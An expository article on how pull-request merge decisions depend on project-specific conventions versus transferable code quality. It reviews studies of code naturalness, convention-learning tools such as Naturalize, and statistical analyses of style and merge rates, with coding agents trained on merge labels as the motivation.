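# Project-Specific Conventions and General Code Quality in Merge Decisions

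## What a merge decision judges, and which parts are local

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared repository, which stores a software project's files and their history. A contributor edits a copy of the code and submits the edit to the project's maintainers, who have the authority to merge it into the main version or close the request. Maintainers judge whether the change works and adds no unnecessary code, which would matter in nearly any project. They also judge whether it follows the project's own conventions, such as its naming style, the internal functions it expects contributors to call and the paperwork it requires.

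How much a merge decision depends on project-specific conventions matters in practice because developers can train coding agents (AI systems that edit repositories and run tests) on past merge decisions. An agent that learns from thousands of projects may pick up good engineering, but it may also pick up a mix of their habits that fits none of them.

### From proposal to merge label

GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages of a pull request on that code-hosting site. The contributor makes a branch (a parallel line of work inside the repository) or a fork (a separate copy), edits the code there and records the edits as commits. Opening the pull request puts the commits, a description and the diff (the removed and added lines) in one place. Automated checks build the code and run its tests. Reviewers read the diff and then comment without a verdict, approve or request changes, the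 three options listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Administrators can require approvals before anyone merges.

Whenever reviewers request changes, the contributor adds commits, GitHub updates the diff, and the reviewers look again. In *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) stress that this process separates writing a change from deciding whether to merge it, since anyone may submit one but only the core team can merge it. The team can also close a pull request as redundant, uninteresting or duplicate, which need not reflect on the code.

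The merge label records the outcome of the decision. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), a study of pull requests written by agents, takes it from GitHub's timestamps. A pull request with a merge time is merged, one with only a closing time is closed unmerged, and one with neither is still open. The record is incomplete. Gousios and colleagues point out that in 2014 GitHub could not detect some merges that maintainers made by hand with Git, the underlying version-control program, so accepted work could look rejected.

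Merge decisions are still attractive as labels because they take no extra work to collect, come from someone who has to keep working with the code, and are plentiful. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to 30 September 2026, and over 40% of September's pull requests began as an agent's draft. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, value pull requests because they pair a stated intention with the code that a project accepted. They collected 16.4 million pull requests, removed unmerged ones, bot activity and other noise, and built a training set of about 2 million from 45,267 repositories, with at most 2,000 from each.

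That recipe uses the label as a filter, so the model trains only on accepted changes. A developer could instead keep both accepted and rejected changes, train a reward model to predict approval, and use its score to train an agent. The rejections would need careful handling, since *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) finds a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests and no visible reason for rejection in 33.1%.

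### Conventions, written and unwritten

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) adopts a definition of convention as "an equilibrium that everyone expects in interactions that have more than one equilibrium". An equilibrium is an arrangement that nobody gains by abandoning alone. For example, people can drive on the left or the right, as long as everyone nearby does the same. Code involves many such choices. A project can write `read_file` or `readFile`, and neither is better in itself, but once the rest of the codebase uses underscores, a lone `readFile` makes later readers wonder whether the difference means something.

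A choice is a project convention only if other choices would also have worked and the project makes this one consistently. In the Microsoft codebase that Allamanis and colleagues use as an example, some empty methods have a space between their braces and others do not, so there is no convention on the point and a contributor can do either. Allamanis and colleagues also see conventions in class layout and design patterns, although Naturalize, their system for learning conventions from existing code, handles only naming and formatting.

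He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, divide conventions into laws, which a project states and enforces, and mores, the common practice that nobody wrote down. Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, has both. One of its laws, stated in the contribution guide, is that every code change needs an entry in the changelog, the running list of what each release alters. The researchers found one of its mores in the source code. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`, which each pick one element from a sequence, all return a configurable "undefined" value when the sequence is empty. This practice doesn't extend to `sum`, which normally returns zero, or `join`, which returns an empty string.

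Someone who adds a new filter therefore has to infer both the norm and where it stops applying. For this reason, He et al. record each norm in four parts: the behaviour, the files it governs, the condition that activates it and any exception. On its own, a rule such as "return undefined on empty input" would be wrong for part of the file it came from.

### Four layers of local choice

The most visible layer is formatting and naming. In February 2014 a Microsoft developer submitted a working C# class, and a colleague asked for clearer parameter names and a shorter constructor line. The parameters changed like this:

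```csharp
// submitted
(QueryResults res, IReadOnlyCollection<string> str, ...)
// checked in
(QueryResults queryResults, IReadOnlyCollection<string> queryStrings, ...)
```

Such requests are common. Allamanis and colleagues read 169 Microsoft code reviews and found feedback about conventions in 38% of them.

A second layer is the reuse of internal helpers and interfaces. A helper is a small function that a project keeps for a recurring job. In this invented case both lines produce the same web address from a title, but the project already has a function for it:

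```python
slug = title.lower().replace(" ", "-")   # written afresh
slug = make_slug(title)                  # existing helper
```

Interfaces, the points where other code connects, raise the same issue with higher stakes. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to Pydantic, a Python data-validation library. The contributor introduced a new form of the library's core schema to conditionally exclude certain extra fields from the output. A reviewer replied that this would break code relying on the public schema and recommended adding a parameter, `extras_ser_exclude_if`, instead. The contributor switched to that design.

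Below these lie architecture and error handling: which part of a program is responsible for what, and who deals with a failure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, give the example of a project that wants certain methods to pass errors up to their callers. They call requirements of this sort design constraints. Each of these functions would be normal somewhere:

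```python
def load_here(path):          # deals with the failure itself
    try:
        return read(path)
    except OSError:
        return None

def load_and_raise(path):     # leaves the failure to the caller
    return read(path)
```

Tests often miss violations of a project's own conventions. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens for language models, repairs malformed Unicode when its encoder fails on it, then tries again. In a study by He and colleagues, an agent added a way to encode text in chunks. Its code called the encoder without this repair step but still passed all 18 functional checks.

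The last layer, the contribution process, surrounds the code: the form of commit messages, the place where tests live, the changelog. In the same experiments another agent extended Jinja's `groupby` filter with a case-sensitivity option. It wrote tests for the synchronous and asynchronous versions and updated the documentation inside the code, and the patch passed 171 functional checks. What it lacked was a line of roughly this kind:

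```
CHANGES.rst, under "Unreleased"
-   The ``groupby`` filter accepts ``case_sensitive``.
```

The program runs identically with or without that line, which is why no functional test could have caught the omission.

### Transferable quality and the conditional rule

A transferable quality is a property of a change that would count in its favour in nearly any project, such as correctness or the absence of needless code. Local fit is how closely a change matches the conventions of the project that receives it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an objection would still apply if the project had settled on the other option and used it throughout. An objection to `readFile` would disappear, but an objection that the function deletes the wrong file would remain.

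Many review comments are partly general and partly local. "Reuse the existing helper" is good advice in any codebase, because two copies of the same logic stop matching when someone fixes only one. But to follow it, a contributor has to know that `make_slug` exists and covers their case, and general skill doesn't provide that knowledge. Similarly, in the Microsoft review, the reviewer complained that `res` and `str` conveyed too little, which is a general point about readable code, but which names would fit depended on the codebase.

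An old bug in Django, a Python web framework, is harder to classify. The bug involved database duplicates, and an early patch added a call to `distinct()`. The patch passed every test and the project accepted it, but reverted it when developers saw that `distinct()` mishandled the duplicates on PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django applications use. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()` instead. Yu and colleagues present the episode as a case of implicit design constraints. Yet a fix that fails on a database people use is a defect by anyone's standard, and only the knowledge of which databases matter is local. When the same researchers gave the issue to an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it also chose `distinct()` and passed the tests.

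SWE-Gate, a benchmark by He and colleagues of 303 repair tasks in 75 Python repositories, deliberately applies reviewers' demands from one project to another. The researchers took demands from real reviews, removed the wording tied to the original project, and looked for code in other projects where each demand would make sense. One demand was that an error about an unsupported data type should name the type, which is reasonable in almost any project. The benchmark shows that some reviewers' demands apply beyond the project they came from. It cannot show what share do, because the researchers first discarded requests about naming, formatting and workflow, then rejected any location where the demand did not suit the surrounding code. Even though the agents were given each constraint in writing, 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests violated it.

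A general rule can also produce local preferences. Python's style guide, *PEP 0008*, ranks consistency with itself below consistency within a project, and puts consistency within a single module or function above both. This is a conditional rule to "do what this project does". A fixed preference, say for underscores, scores a change *x* by itself, while the conditional rule scores the pair (*x*, *r*), where *r* is the receiving repository, so the same rule favours underscores in one repository and capitals in another. An agent that followed it would not need a stored list of every project's habits, but would need to examine the surrounding code before writing.

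Nearby code can be a misleading guide to a project's conventions. If a contributor modelled a new Jinja filter that picks one element on the nearby `sum` filter, it would return zero where the project's practice calls for an undefined value. Old code may also follow a habit that the maintainers are trying to drop.

### One bug fix in two projects

Take two invented projects. Alder is a small command-line tool with three settings, and Birch is a server with sixty. Both contain a function that reads a timeout from a settings file, and both crash when a user leaves the value blank. A contributor sends each of them the same fix:

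```python
def read_timeout(settings):
    value = settings.get("timeout")
    if not value:
        return 30
    return int(value)
```

A blank or missing value now gives 30 seconds, and "45" gives 45. The tests pass in both projects. Alder's maintainer merges the change that afternoon.

Birch's maintainer requests changes. Every other setting in Birch goes through a helper, `setting_or_default`, which looks up blank and missing values in a single table of defaults. The maintainer wants this instead, plus a release note:

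```python
def read_timeout(settings):
    return int(setting_or_default(settings, "timeout"))
```

The contributor never replies, and the maintainer closes the pull request a month later. The same diff now has opposite labels. If the contributor had made the revision, Birch's label would also be "merged", and only the review comments would record the local objection.

Alder's maintainer, in turn, could fairly call Birch's version needless code, because Alder has no such helper and a contributor would have to add the function and a table of defaults to serve three settings. A patch that always returns 30 would stop the crash in both projects but ignore what the user asked for.

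| Patch | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a blank value inside the function | merged | closed unmerged |
| Use a shared helper and a table of defaults | refused as needless code | merged |
| Always return 30 | refused | refused |

Correctness explains the bottom row. The other two rows follow from the conditional rule and how each project treats blank settings. Birch's habit also has a practical reason, since a single table of defaults saves trouble when there are sixty settings. Alder might adopt one if it grew.

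How often local fit decides a merge depends on the reasons for individual decisions within a project. How much merge rates differ between projects is a separate question, because Alder and Birch could each merge eight pull requests in ten but disagree about which eight, or share every convention but have different rates because one attracts more careless submissions. What a model learns from the merge labels also depends on its training data. If the data contain only diffs, the first patch in the table appears once as a success and once as a failure, with nothing to explain the difference. If the data include the surrounding repository, they also contain the explanation, but experiments are needed to show whether a model learns it.

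## Studies that learn conventions from source code

How well a change fits a project's conventions can affect a merge decision only if developers write code differently in different projects. Researchers have measured these differences with language models, which estimate how likely each piece of text is to follow the text before it. If a model trained on one project's code predicts that project's code better than a model trained on other code does, the project's code has regularities that the other code lacks.

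### Cross-entropy

A language model for code works on tokens, such as names, brackets and operators. Most of the early studies used n-gram models, which count short sequences of tokens. A trigram model, for instance, looks up how often each token followed the previous two in the training code. A correction called smoothing reserves a little probability for sequences that never occurred in that code.

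Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, scored such models by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

$$H_M(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_M(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

Here *s* is a stretch of code consisting of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and *p* is the probability that the model *M* assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A token contributes 0 bits if its probability is 1, 1 bit if its probability is 1/2, and another bit for each further halving.

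Take the start of the fix that Birch's maintainer wanted, `return int(setting_or_default`, and suppose that two models give its four tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Model of Birch's code | Bits | Model of other projects | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `int` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| `(` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `setting_or_default` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/1024 | 10 |

The cross-entropy is 4/4 = 1 bit per token under the first model and 13/4 = 3.25 bits under the second. The whole gap comes from the name of one helper that only Birch has.

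### Projects are most predictable from their own code

Hindle and colleagues found that code is more repetitive than English. Their models of English levelled out at just under 8 bits per token, while some Java projects fell below 2. To check whether Java's strict grammar alone explained this, they trained a trigram model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. They also tested part of each project with a model trained on the rest of that project. All ten were easier to predict from their own code, and the grammar can't explain this difference because all ten share it.

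Some of that advantage has causes other than convention. When Hindle and colleagues sorted 593 Ubuntu software packages into ten categories, such as mail, graphics and web, they found much more repetition within a category than between categories. Two mail programs resemble each other because both deal with mailboxes and attachments, whether or not their developers agree about style. The researchers also split each corpus by line rather than by file, so a test passage could come from a file that was partly in the training data.

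A study inside a single company removes some of these differences. In 2015 Saraiva, Bird and Zimmermann, in *Products, Developers, and Milestones*, compared models of the C# code in individual Microsoft Office applications with one model of all the Office code. The application's own model did better each time, although the Office-wide model drew on far more code:

| Test code | Application's own model (bits) | Office-wide model (bits) |
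|---|---|---|
| Word | 11.84 | 15.37 |
| Excel | 13.86 | 15.52 |
| PowerPoint | 14.75 | 15.33 |

They then built a separate model from the changes of each of the five most active developers who had worked on all three applications. In all 15 comparisons, a model of the developer's code for the application in question beat a model of all their code for Office. So the patterns weren't just personal habits that developers carried between applications.

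The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size. Saraiva and colleagues used additive smoothing, which adds a small constant to the count of every possible token. This takes more probability away from tokens that do occur when the vocabulary is larger, as it was for the Office-wide model. The smoothing may partly explain why that model did worse and why all the figures are much higher than in other studies.

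### Names account for most of the surprise

In *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, Allamanis and Sutton (2013) collected 14,807 Java projects from GitHub to find out which parts of code vary. They trained a trigram model on 10,968 of them and tested it on projects outside the training set. Its cross-entropy on those projects averaged 4.9 bits, compared with about 6 bits in earlier work by Hindle and colleagues. A general model of code therefore carries over to new projects and improves with more data.

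They next replaced every identifier (a name the programmer chooses, such as a variable or function name) and every literal value with a placeholder. A second model, trained on this modified code, only had to predict that some name would come next, not which one. It stopped improving after about 100,000 lines of training code, having learned all it could about Java's structure. The full model was still improving after millions of lines because it was still learning names. For the average method in the test projects, the cross-entropy was 5.62 bits with names and literals and 2.67 bits without them.

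Variable names were the hardest identifiers to predict. They added about 0.9 bits per token, compared with 0.5 for type names and 0.2 for method names. An average test project also introduced 56 identifiers per thousand lines that did not appear in the training projects, such as `requiredSnapshotScheduling`.

Cross-entropy reflects what is unusual about a project, so those 3 bits do not measure the share of code that follows local conventions. They partly reflect the project's subject matter. A name that appears once in one project is very surprising, for example, but it neither follows nor breaks a convention. Cross-entropy also misses conventions that the project shares with the rest of the language. When a Python project uses underscores as most Python code does, a general model predicts them easily, even if the maintainers insist on them.

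### Nearby code compared with more code

If so much of the surprise lies in names, and developers use those names over and over in one place, then a model should gain from giving extra weight to nearby code. Tu, Su and Devanbu called this property localness and in 2014 introduced a cache model to exploit it. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) gives the formula:

$$P(t \mid h, \text{cache}) = \lambda \, P_{\text{general}}(t \mid h) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{cache}}(t \mid h)$$

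The first probability comes from the large training corpus and the second from a small cache of recent local code. Both estimate the next token *t* from the preceding tokens *h*. The weight λ depends on how often *h* has occurred in the cache, so the general model gets more weight when *h* is rare there. Suppose the general model gives `setting_or_default` a probability of 1/1024, the cache gives it 1/2, and λ is 1/2. The mixture is then about 1/4, and encoding the name takes about 2 bits instead of 10.

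*Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* (Hellendoorn and Devanbu, 2017) extended this kind of cache from a single file to the whole project. Its nested model keeps separate counts for the current file, each directory above it, the whole project and all other projects. It averages the predictions from the most general level to the most local, so the nearest code has the most influence.

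They trained on 107 Java projects and tested on 38 others. In the most realistic setting, a developer opens one file in an existing project, and the model can use every other file in it. The "flat" models in this table had access to those files too, but threw them into one pile with the code of the 107 training projects:

| Cross-entropy in bits | Without a cache for the current file | With it |
|---|---|---|
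| Flat: all code in one pile | 5.30 | 3.32 |
| Nested: nearer code counts for more | 2.94 | 2.23 |

Moving from the flat to the nested model cut the cross-entropy by more than 2 bits without adding any training code. The flat model's counts already contained the information about the project, but the other projects' code outweighed it. When Hellendoorn and Devanbu added more general code by training the nested model with a cache on the full set of training projects, roughly a hundred times as many, its cross-entropy fell by only 0.06 bits.

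The swamping is partly a weakness of n-gram models, which cannot learn that the same two tokens should lead to different continuations in different projects. Neural networks are more flexible, and Hellendoorn and Devanbu also tested LSTMs, which were then commonly used for text. The smaller of their two LSTMs went from 3.22 bits on unfamiliar projects to 1.84 when it could keep learning from each test file after predicting it. The nested cache model reached 1.70 under the same conditions.

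Those figures overstate the networks' performance, because the researchers had to limit the vocabulary to about 74,000 tokens and gave a network credit for predicting "unknown" in place of any other name. Without that credit, on the first million test tokens, the LSTM scored 3.93 bits and the nested model 1.92. A mixture of the two did best, at 1.25. The LSTM was better on the tokens in its vocabulary and the nested model supplied the names outside it, so general and local knowledge each contributed something the other lacked.

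Later neural models have kept some form of local memory. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) describes a network that has an open vocabulary but still uses a cache of recently used identifiers, which supplied 30% of the weight in each prediction. *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models* (2021) examines a neural model that predicts text partly by looking up similar passages. The model's internal representations did not sufficiently reflect which project and subdirectory a passage came from, and its predictions improved when the researchers added that information explicitly.

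### How Naturalize suggests a name

Naturalize, the system built by Allamanis and colleagues, goes beyond measurement by using a model of the codebase to suggest changes. In the Microsoft review described earlier, a colleague objected to the parameter name `res` in `QueryResults res`. Naturalize would handle that parameter in three steps.

Naturalize first proposes alternatives to the name `res`. It collects every place where the code uses `res`, together with the few tokens on either side, and searches the rest of the project for other names that appear between the same tokens. This might turn up `results` and `queryResults`. For each candidate, it makes a copy of the code with every `res` replaced by the new name.

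Then it scores the copies with an n-gram model of the project. The score is the average log probability per token, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so a higher score means more typical code. Even a very common name such as `i` would score poorly for a `QueryResults` variable, because `QueryResults i` is rare.

Finally, Naturalize suggests a replacement only if it scores higher than the original name by a set margin. To choose the margin, the researchers ran the system on existing code, which they assumed to be conventional, and limited how often it suggested changes. Because of this margin, Naturalize makes no suggestion where the project is inconsistent, such as on the space between the braces of an empty method.

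A rare name may correctly signal that the code does something rare. During training, Naturalize therefore replaces every name that occurs only once with the same "unknown" token, which it then ranks alongside the other candidates. If the token ranks first, a rare name suits the context and Naturalize keeps the original. With reasonable margins, the system tried to replace only about 20% of the names it had never seen.

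The system turns spaces, indents and line breaks into tokens, so it can compare formatting choices such as `if(` and `if (` just as it compares two names.

### What Naturalize got right, and what transferred

Allamanis and colleagues tested the system on ten popular Java projects. They hid one file at a time, trained the system on the project's other files, and checked whether it could recover the names in the hidden file. Its top suggestions were 94% accurate when it made suggestions at half of the possible places. For formatting, it was 98% accurate when it decided half of the whitespace in a file.

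The 94% applies to the half of the names where the system was most confident. It also counts names like `i` for a loop counter, which can be recovered without knowing the project, together with names like `queryResults`, which might require that knowledge. Detecting a violation was harder than predicting a name. When the researchers altered one name or one piece of spacing in a method, the system caught 40% of the altered methods at a setting that allowed it to wrongly reject 5% of unaltered ones.

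A preprint of the paper also reports a test of transfer between projects, which the published version omitted for lack of space. The researchers trained a second, general model on the 10,968 projects from Allamanis and Sutton's collection and averaged its probabilities with those of the project's own model. At a suggestion rate of 60%, accuracy rose by about 3% for variables and types and by about 10% for method calls. The gain was smaller at lower rates, which suggests that the general model mostly helped where the project's own code provided weak evidence.

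Method calls probably gained the most because many of them go to libraries that thousands of projects use. Variable names overlap less across projects, with only 14.8% shared on average, so other projects added modestly to what the system could learn about names from the project itself.

### Learned formatters

Formatting is the easiest kind of convention to learn, and several tools learn only that. *Towards a Universal Code Formatter through Machine Learning* (2016) introduced CodeBuff, which produces a formatter from a language's grammar and a few example files, without written style rules. *STYLE-ANALYZER* (2019) set out to fix inconsistencies with models whose decisions people can read, which is difficult with CodeBuff's method of matching each case to its nearest examples. It also pointed out that CodeBuff couldn't handle files that mix tabs with spaces or single with double quotation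 marks, and that Naturalize's suggestions could change what a program does. *Styler* (2019) instead starts with a project's written rules and learns to repair the violations that a rule checker reports.

Projects differ in these settings. Allamanis and colleagues found 349 different configuration files for one popular Java formatter in their collection of projects. Once a project has such a file, any contributor, including a coding agent, can run the formatter before submitting a change. Running it does not reveal that `setting_or_default` exists, but it does take care of formatting, so an agent hardly needs to learn that visible part of a project's conventions from merge decisions.

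### The default style of large language models

Large language models also bring their own coding habits to whatever project they work on. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compared human and model answers to the same common programming tasks. The models' code averaged 1,801 characters and about 50 lines, against 552 characters and 14 lines for the human answers. The models tended to wrap the solution in functions, import more supporting modules and add error handling.

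These habits matter for local fit because a project might not want extra error handling if it leaves errors to the caller, as the one in Yu and colleagues' example does. The threefold difference in length is a poor guide to what happens inside a project, though, because the human answers were short fragments that left out much of the surrounding program. A developer adding to a real codebase would not write that way either.

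Models seem to follow the naming conventions of the language they are writing in. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared GitHub repositories created in September 2025 whose commits showed detectable signs of language-model use with those whose commits did not. Python function names averaged 15.99 characters in the first group and 13.69 in the second. The first group also made more use of the capitalisation pattern that was already most common in each language. The study found no sign of a single style spreading across all languages.

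*code_transformed* (2025) found that in C and C++ repositories, names with underscores became more common over time for both variables and functions, while all-lowercase variable names declined. Both trends bring names closer to the style the study found in code generated by older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that people may be picking up the models' style, but their data can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that models now write more of the code on GitHub.

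If models strengthen each language's majority style, they will have little effect on projects that already follow it but will create problems for projects with a different convention. The averages don't show how large those problems are, because they compare groups of repositories, and a group's average can change without its projects becoming more alike.

None of these three studies measures how well a model adapts to a codebase with an established style. Two of them took their samples of model-written code from standalone tasks, and the third looked at new repositories, which had little existing code to imitate. A current model can read the surrounding files as part of its input, which gives it the same information that Hellendoorn and Devanbu's nested model had to collect by counting, but it may not use that information. The agent that extended Jinja's `groupby` filter was working inside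 the Jinja repository and still left out the changelog entry.

### From regular code to merge decisions

All of these models learned from code that a project had already accepted. That code would look the same whether maintainers had rejected changes that didn't fit, contributors had copied the code around them, a formatter had tidied every change, or reviewers had asked for corrections before merging. These studies show that projects have conventions and that a program can learn many of them, but they cannot show how often maintainers reject a change for breaking one.

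Allamanis and colleagues came closest to testing whether conventions affect merge decisions. They sent five projects 18 patches containing high-confidence renamings suggested by Naturalize. Four projects merged 14 of their 15 patches, and the fifth ignored its three. Maintainers were evidently willing to accept changes made only for consistency.

That isn't evidence that the projects would have rejected the inconsistent names, because each project had already let them into its code. The researchers also read 1,000 commit messages from eight open-source projects and found that 4% mentioned a change made to follow conventions. This is probably an underestimate, since developers don't always mention such changes. The finding confirms that some violations get past review and that developers clean them up later.

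The testing framework JUnit gave the most informative response. Its developers merged the pull request but did not accept two of the renamings as proposed. For one, they thought of a more meaningful name. For the other, Naturalize had suggested changing `e` to `t`, and a developer replied: "Renaming e to t is no improvement, because we should consistently use e." The researchers then pointed out the places in JUnit's code that used `t` and had led to the suggestion, and the developers changed them all to `e`. Naturalize's suggestion correctly reflected how the code was written, but the maintainers had a different rule in mind.

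## Records of past decisions: local fit against general defects

Unlike accepted code, closed pull requests include the changes that maintainers rejected. Some researchers compare merged and rejected changes by measuring how far each departs from the project that received it, and others by counting how often each breaks rules meant for any project. The numbers don't support the conclusion that maintainers care about fit and not about quality, though a quick reading of the results suggests it.

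### Relative and absolute measures

Both kinds of measure can start from the same checker, a program that reads code and reports where it breaks a list of rules. Suppose that one rule forbids tab characters and that a pull request edits a single file:

| File before the change | File after the change | Relative measure | Absolute measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tabs | No tabs | consistent | clean |
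| No tabs | Tabs | inconsistent | violation |
| Tabs | More tabs | consistent | violation |
| Tabs | No tabs | inconsistent | clean |

Measures of local fit and rule compliance give the same result when a file already follows the rule, and opposite results when it doesn't. For example, if the rule requires spaces but the file uses tabs, a contributor who adds tab-indented lines matches the file but breaks the rule, while one who converts the file to spaces follows the rule but departs from the file's existing style.

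An absolute count of rule violations measures quality that carries over between projects only if the rules cover things that matter in every project. A ban on tabs does not meet that condition, and many of the rules in the studies below are similar.

### Do rejected changes look less like the project?

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used cross-entropy to measure how closely code contributions resembled the project's existing code. Rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones, and less similar changes were more likely to receive a thorough review. Contributors with more experience also wrote code closer to the project's style. This may be because newcomers learn the style over time, or because those who don't learn it stop contributing.

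A language model can be used without a list of conventions, but it responds to what a change contains, not to what it omits. Birch's maintainer refused the fix because it didn't use `setting_or_default`. The code it did contain, such as `if not value` and `return 30`, was ordinary, and a model of Birch's code might assign it a high probability.

Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, used an explicit list instead. They took 37 criteria from Google's and Oracle's style guides for Java, such as a maximum line length of 100 characters, and ran a checker on every edited file before and after the change. The inconsistency of a pull request that edits the files *F* is

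$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{37} \max_{f \in F}\,(o_{fi} \oplus m_{fi})$$

Here *o* is 1 if the original file *f* breaks criterion *i*, *m* is 1 if the modified file does, and ⊕ gives 1 when the two differ. The score is therefore the number of criteria that at least one file started or stopped breaking. Across 50,092 closed pull requests from 117 Java projects, the median score was 1 and the mean was 2.12. Line length was the most common inconsistency, affecting almost 30% of pull requests.

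This is a coarse measure of fit. A single overlong line marks a file as breaking the criterion, and a contributor can then add any number of overlong lines and still count as consistent. Zou and colleagues point out that their method would miss a 200-character line in a project that allows 140, because both exceed 100. The method also ignores new files, which have no earlier version to compare with. None of the 37 criteria concerns internal helpers, architecture or the contribution process, so the study tests only the most visible local conventions.

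### How much style inconsistency explains

Zou and colleagues fitted a regression model that gives each project its own baseline merge rate, to avoid comparing a strict project's rejections with a lenient project's merges. They also controlled for the number of files changed, the average commit size, the project's forks, age, core developers and open pull requests, and the contributor's earlier issues and merged pull requests.

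Style inconsistency still lowered the chance of a merge. The coefficients are easier to read as probabilities. For a pull request with average values in a typical project, the model predicts a merge 88% of the time. Raising one factor by one standard deviation (on the logarithmic scale that the model uses) changes the prediction roughly as follows:

| Factor raised by one standard deviation | Coefficient | Predicted merge rate |
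|---|---|---|
| Style inconsistency | −0.276 | 85% |
| Open pull requests in the project | −0.321 | 84% |
| Contributor's earlier merged pull requests | 0.874 | 95% |

So the contributor's record has about three times the weight of style, and a busy queue does slightly more damage than an inconsistent change.

The researchers also report an effect size, Cohen's *f*², which compares the variance that the model explains with and without style:

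$$f^2 = \frac{R^2_{\text{with}} - R^2_{\text{without}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{with}}} = \frac{0.312 - 0.291}{1 - 0.312} \approx 3.1\%$$

By convention, 2% is the minimum for a small effect and 15% for a medium one. The 3.1% figure may be too high, because the paper's effect size is defined using the variance explained by the measured factors alone, but calculated using the variance explained by those factors and the project's identity together. With the values that match the definition, 0.168 and 0.155, the effect is about 1.6%, which is below the 2% minimum.

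The style score is also hard to separate from the size of the change. A pull request that edits forty files has forty chances to become inconsistent on each criterion, and the number of files had a correlation of 0.74 with the style score. To handle this, the researchers predicted each size measure from the style score and used only the unpredicted remainder as a control. This method attributes any effect that style and size share to style. If maintainers dislike large changes for reasons unrelated to style, the style coefficient includes some of that dislike. The crude scoring probably biases the coefficient in the opposite direction, since noise in a measure of fit tends to make its effect look smaller.

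When the researchers tested the criteria one at a time, only tabs (2.5%) and line length (2.0%) reached the threshold for a small effect on merging, and an automatic formatter can correct both.

Inconsistent changes also took longer to close, and this effect was somewhat larger, at 4.8%. Line length and missing documentation comments mattered most. Size is again a possible explanation, but *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) makes it less likely. It examined 845,316 pull requests from popular projects and found no relationship between size and time to merge. The comparison is imperfect because Zou and colleagues also timed rejected pull requests, and in their model larger changes did take slightly longer.

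If most style problems are easy to fix, we would expect them to affect how long a contribution takes more than whether it is merged. For example, a reviewer asks for spaces instead of tabs, the contributor makes the change a day later, and the maintainer merges it. Hellendoorn and colleagues' finding about thorough reviews is consistent with this explanation.

The two studies differ on experience. Zou and colleagues compared whole projects and found no clear link between the share of fully consistent pull requests and the average number of pull requests that a project's contributors had previously had merged or closed. Projects whose contributors had changed more lines of code had slightly fewer consistent pull requests, with a correlation of −0.24. But project averages can't show whether an individual improves with practice, and people who have changed many lines may simply submit larger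 changes.

### Do rejected changes break more rules?

Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2020), in *Does code quality affect pull request acceptance?*, used an absolute measure of code quality. They ran PMD, a widely used Java checker, on 36,344 pull requests from 28 well-known projects and kept only the violations that each change introduced, which totaled 4.7 million across 253 rules.

The researchers then trained eight kinds of classifier to predict acceptance from the number of times a pull request violated each rule. They judged the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen accepted pull request above a randomly chosen rejected one. The classifiers averaged between 49.8% and 51.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also measured each rule's importance by removing it from the data and retraining, and no rule's importance exceeded 1%. Finally,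 they read 1,705 rejected and 1,929 accepted pull requests and found no rejection for quality reasons. They concluded that violations do not affect acceptance at all.

Their own totals are hard to square with that:

| | At least one violation | No violation | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10,563 | 8,558 | 55% |
| Rejected | 11,228 | 5,528 | 67% |

Put the other way round, maintainers accepted 61% of the pull requests without a violation and 48% of those with one. Lenarduzzi and colleagues report a χ² value of 0.12 for this table and take it as evidence of independence. But χ² measures how far the counts depart from what independence would produce, and these counts give a value of about 518, when anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The reported 0.12 matches a different statistic, the phi coefficient, which measures the strength of an association:

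$$\varphi = \sqrt{\chi^2/N} = \sqrt{518/35{,}877} \approx 0.12$$

A phi of 0.12 is weak, but it isn't zero.

The classifiers may have missed the association because it lies between projects and not within them. Hibernate accepted 16% of its pull requests, which averaged 191 violations each, while Guacamole's client accepted 92% and averaged 19. If projects that reject more pull requests also receive changes with more violations, the combined table will show an association even when no maintainer cares about PMD's rules. The researchers trained their classifiers on each project separately, which removes this effect, and found almost nothing. Their conclusion on this point may therefore be right, but for a better reason than the one they give.

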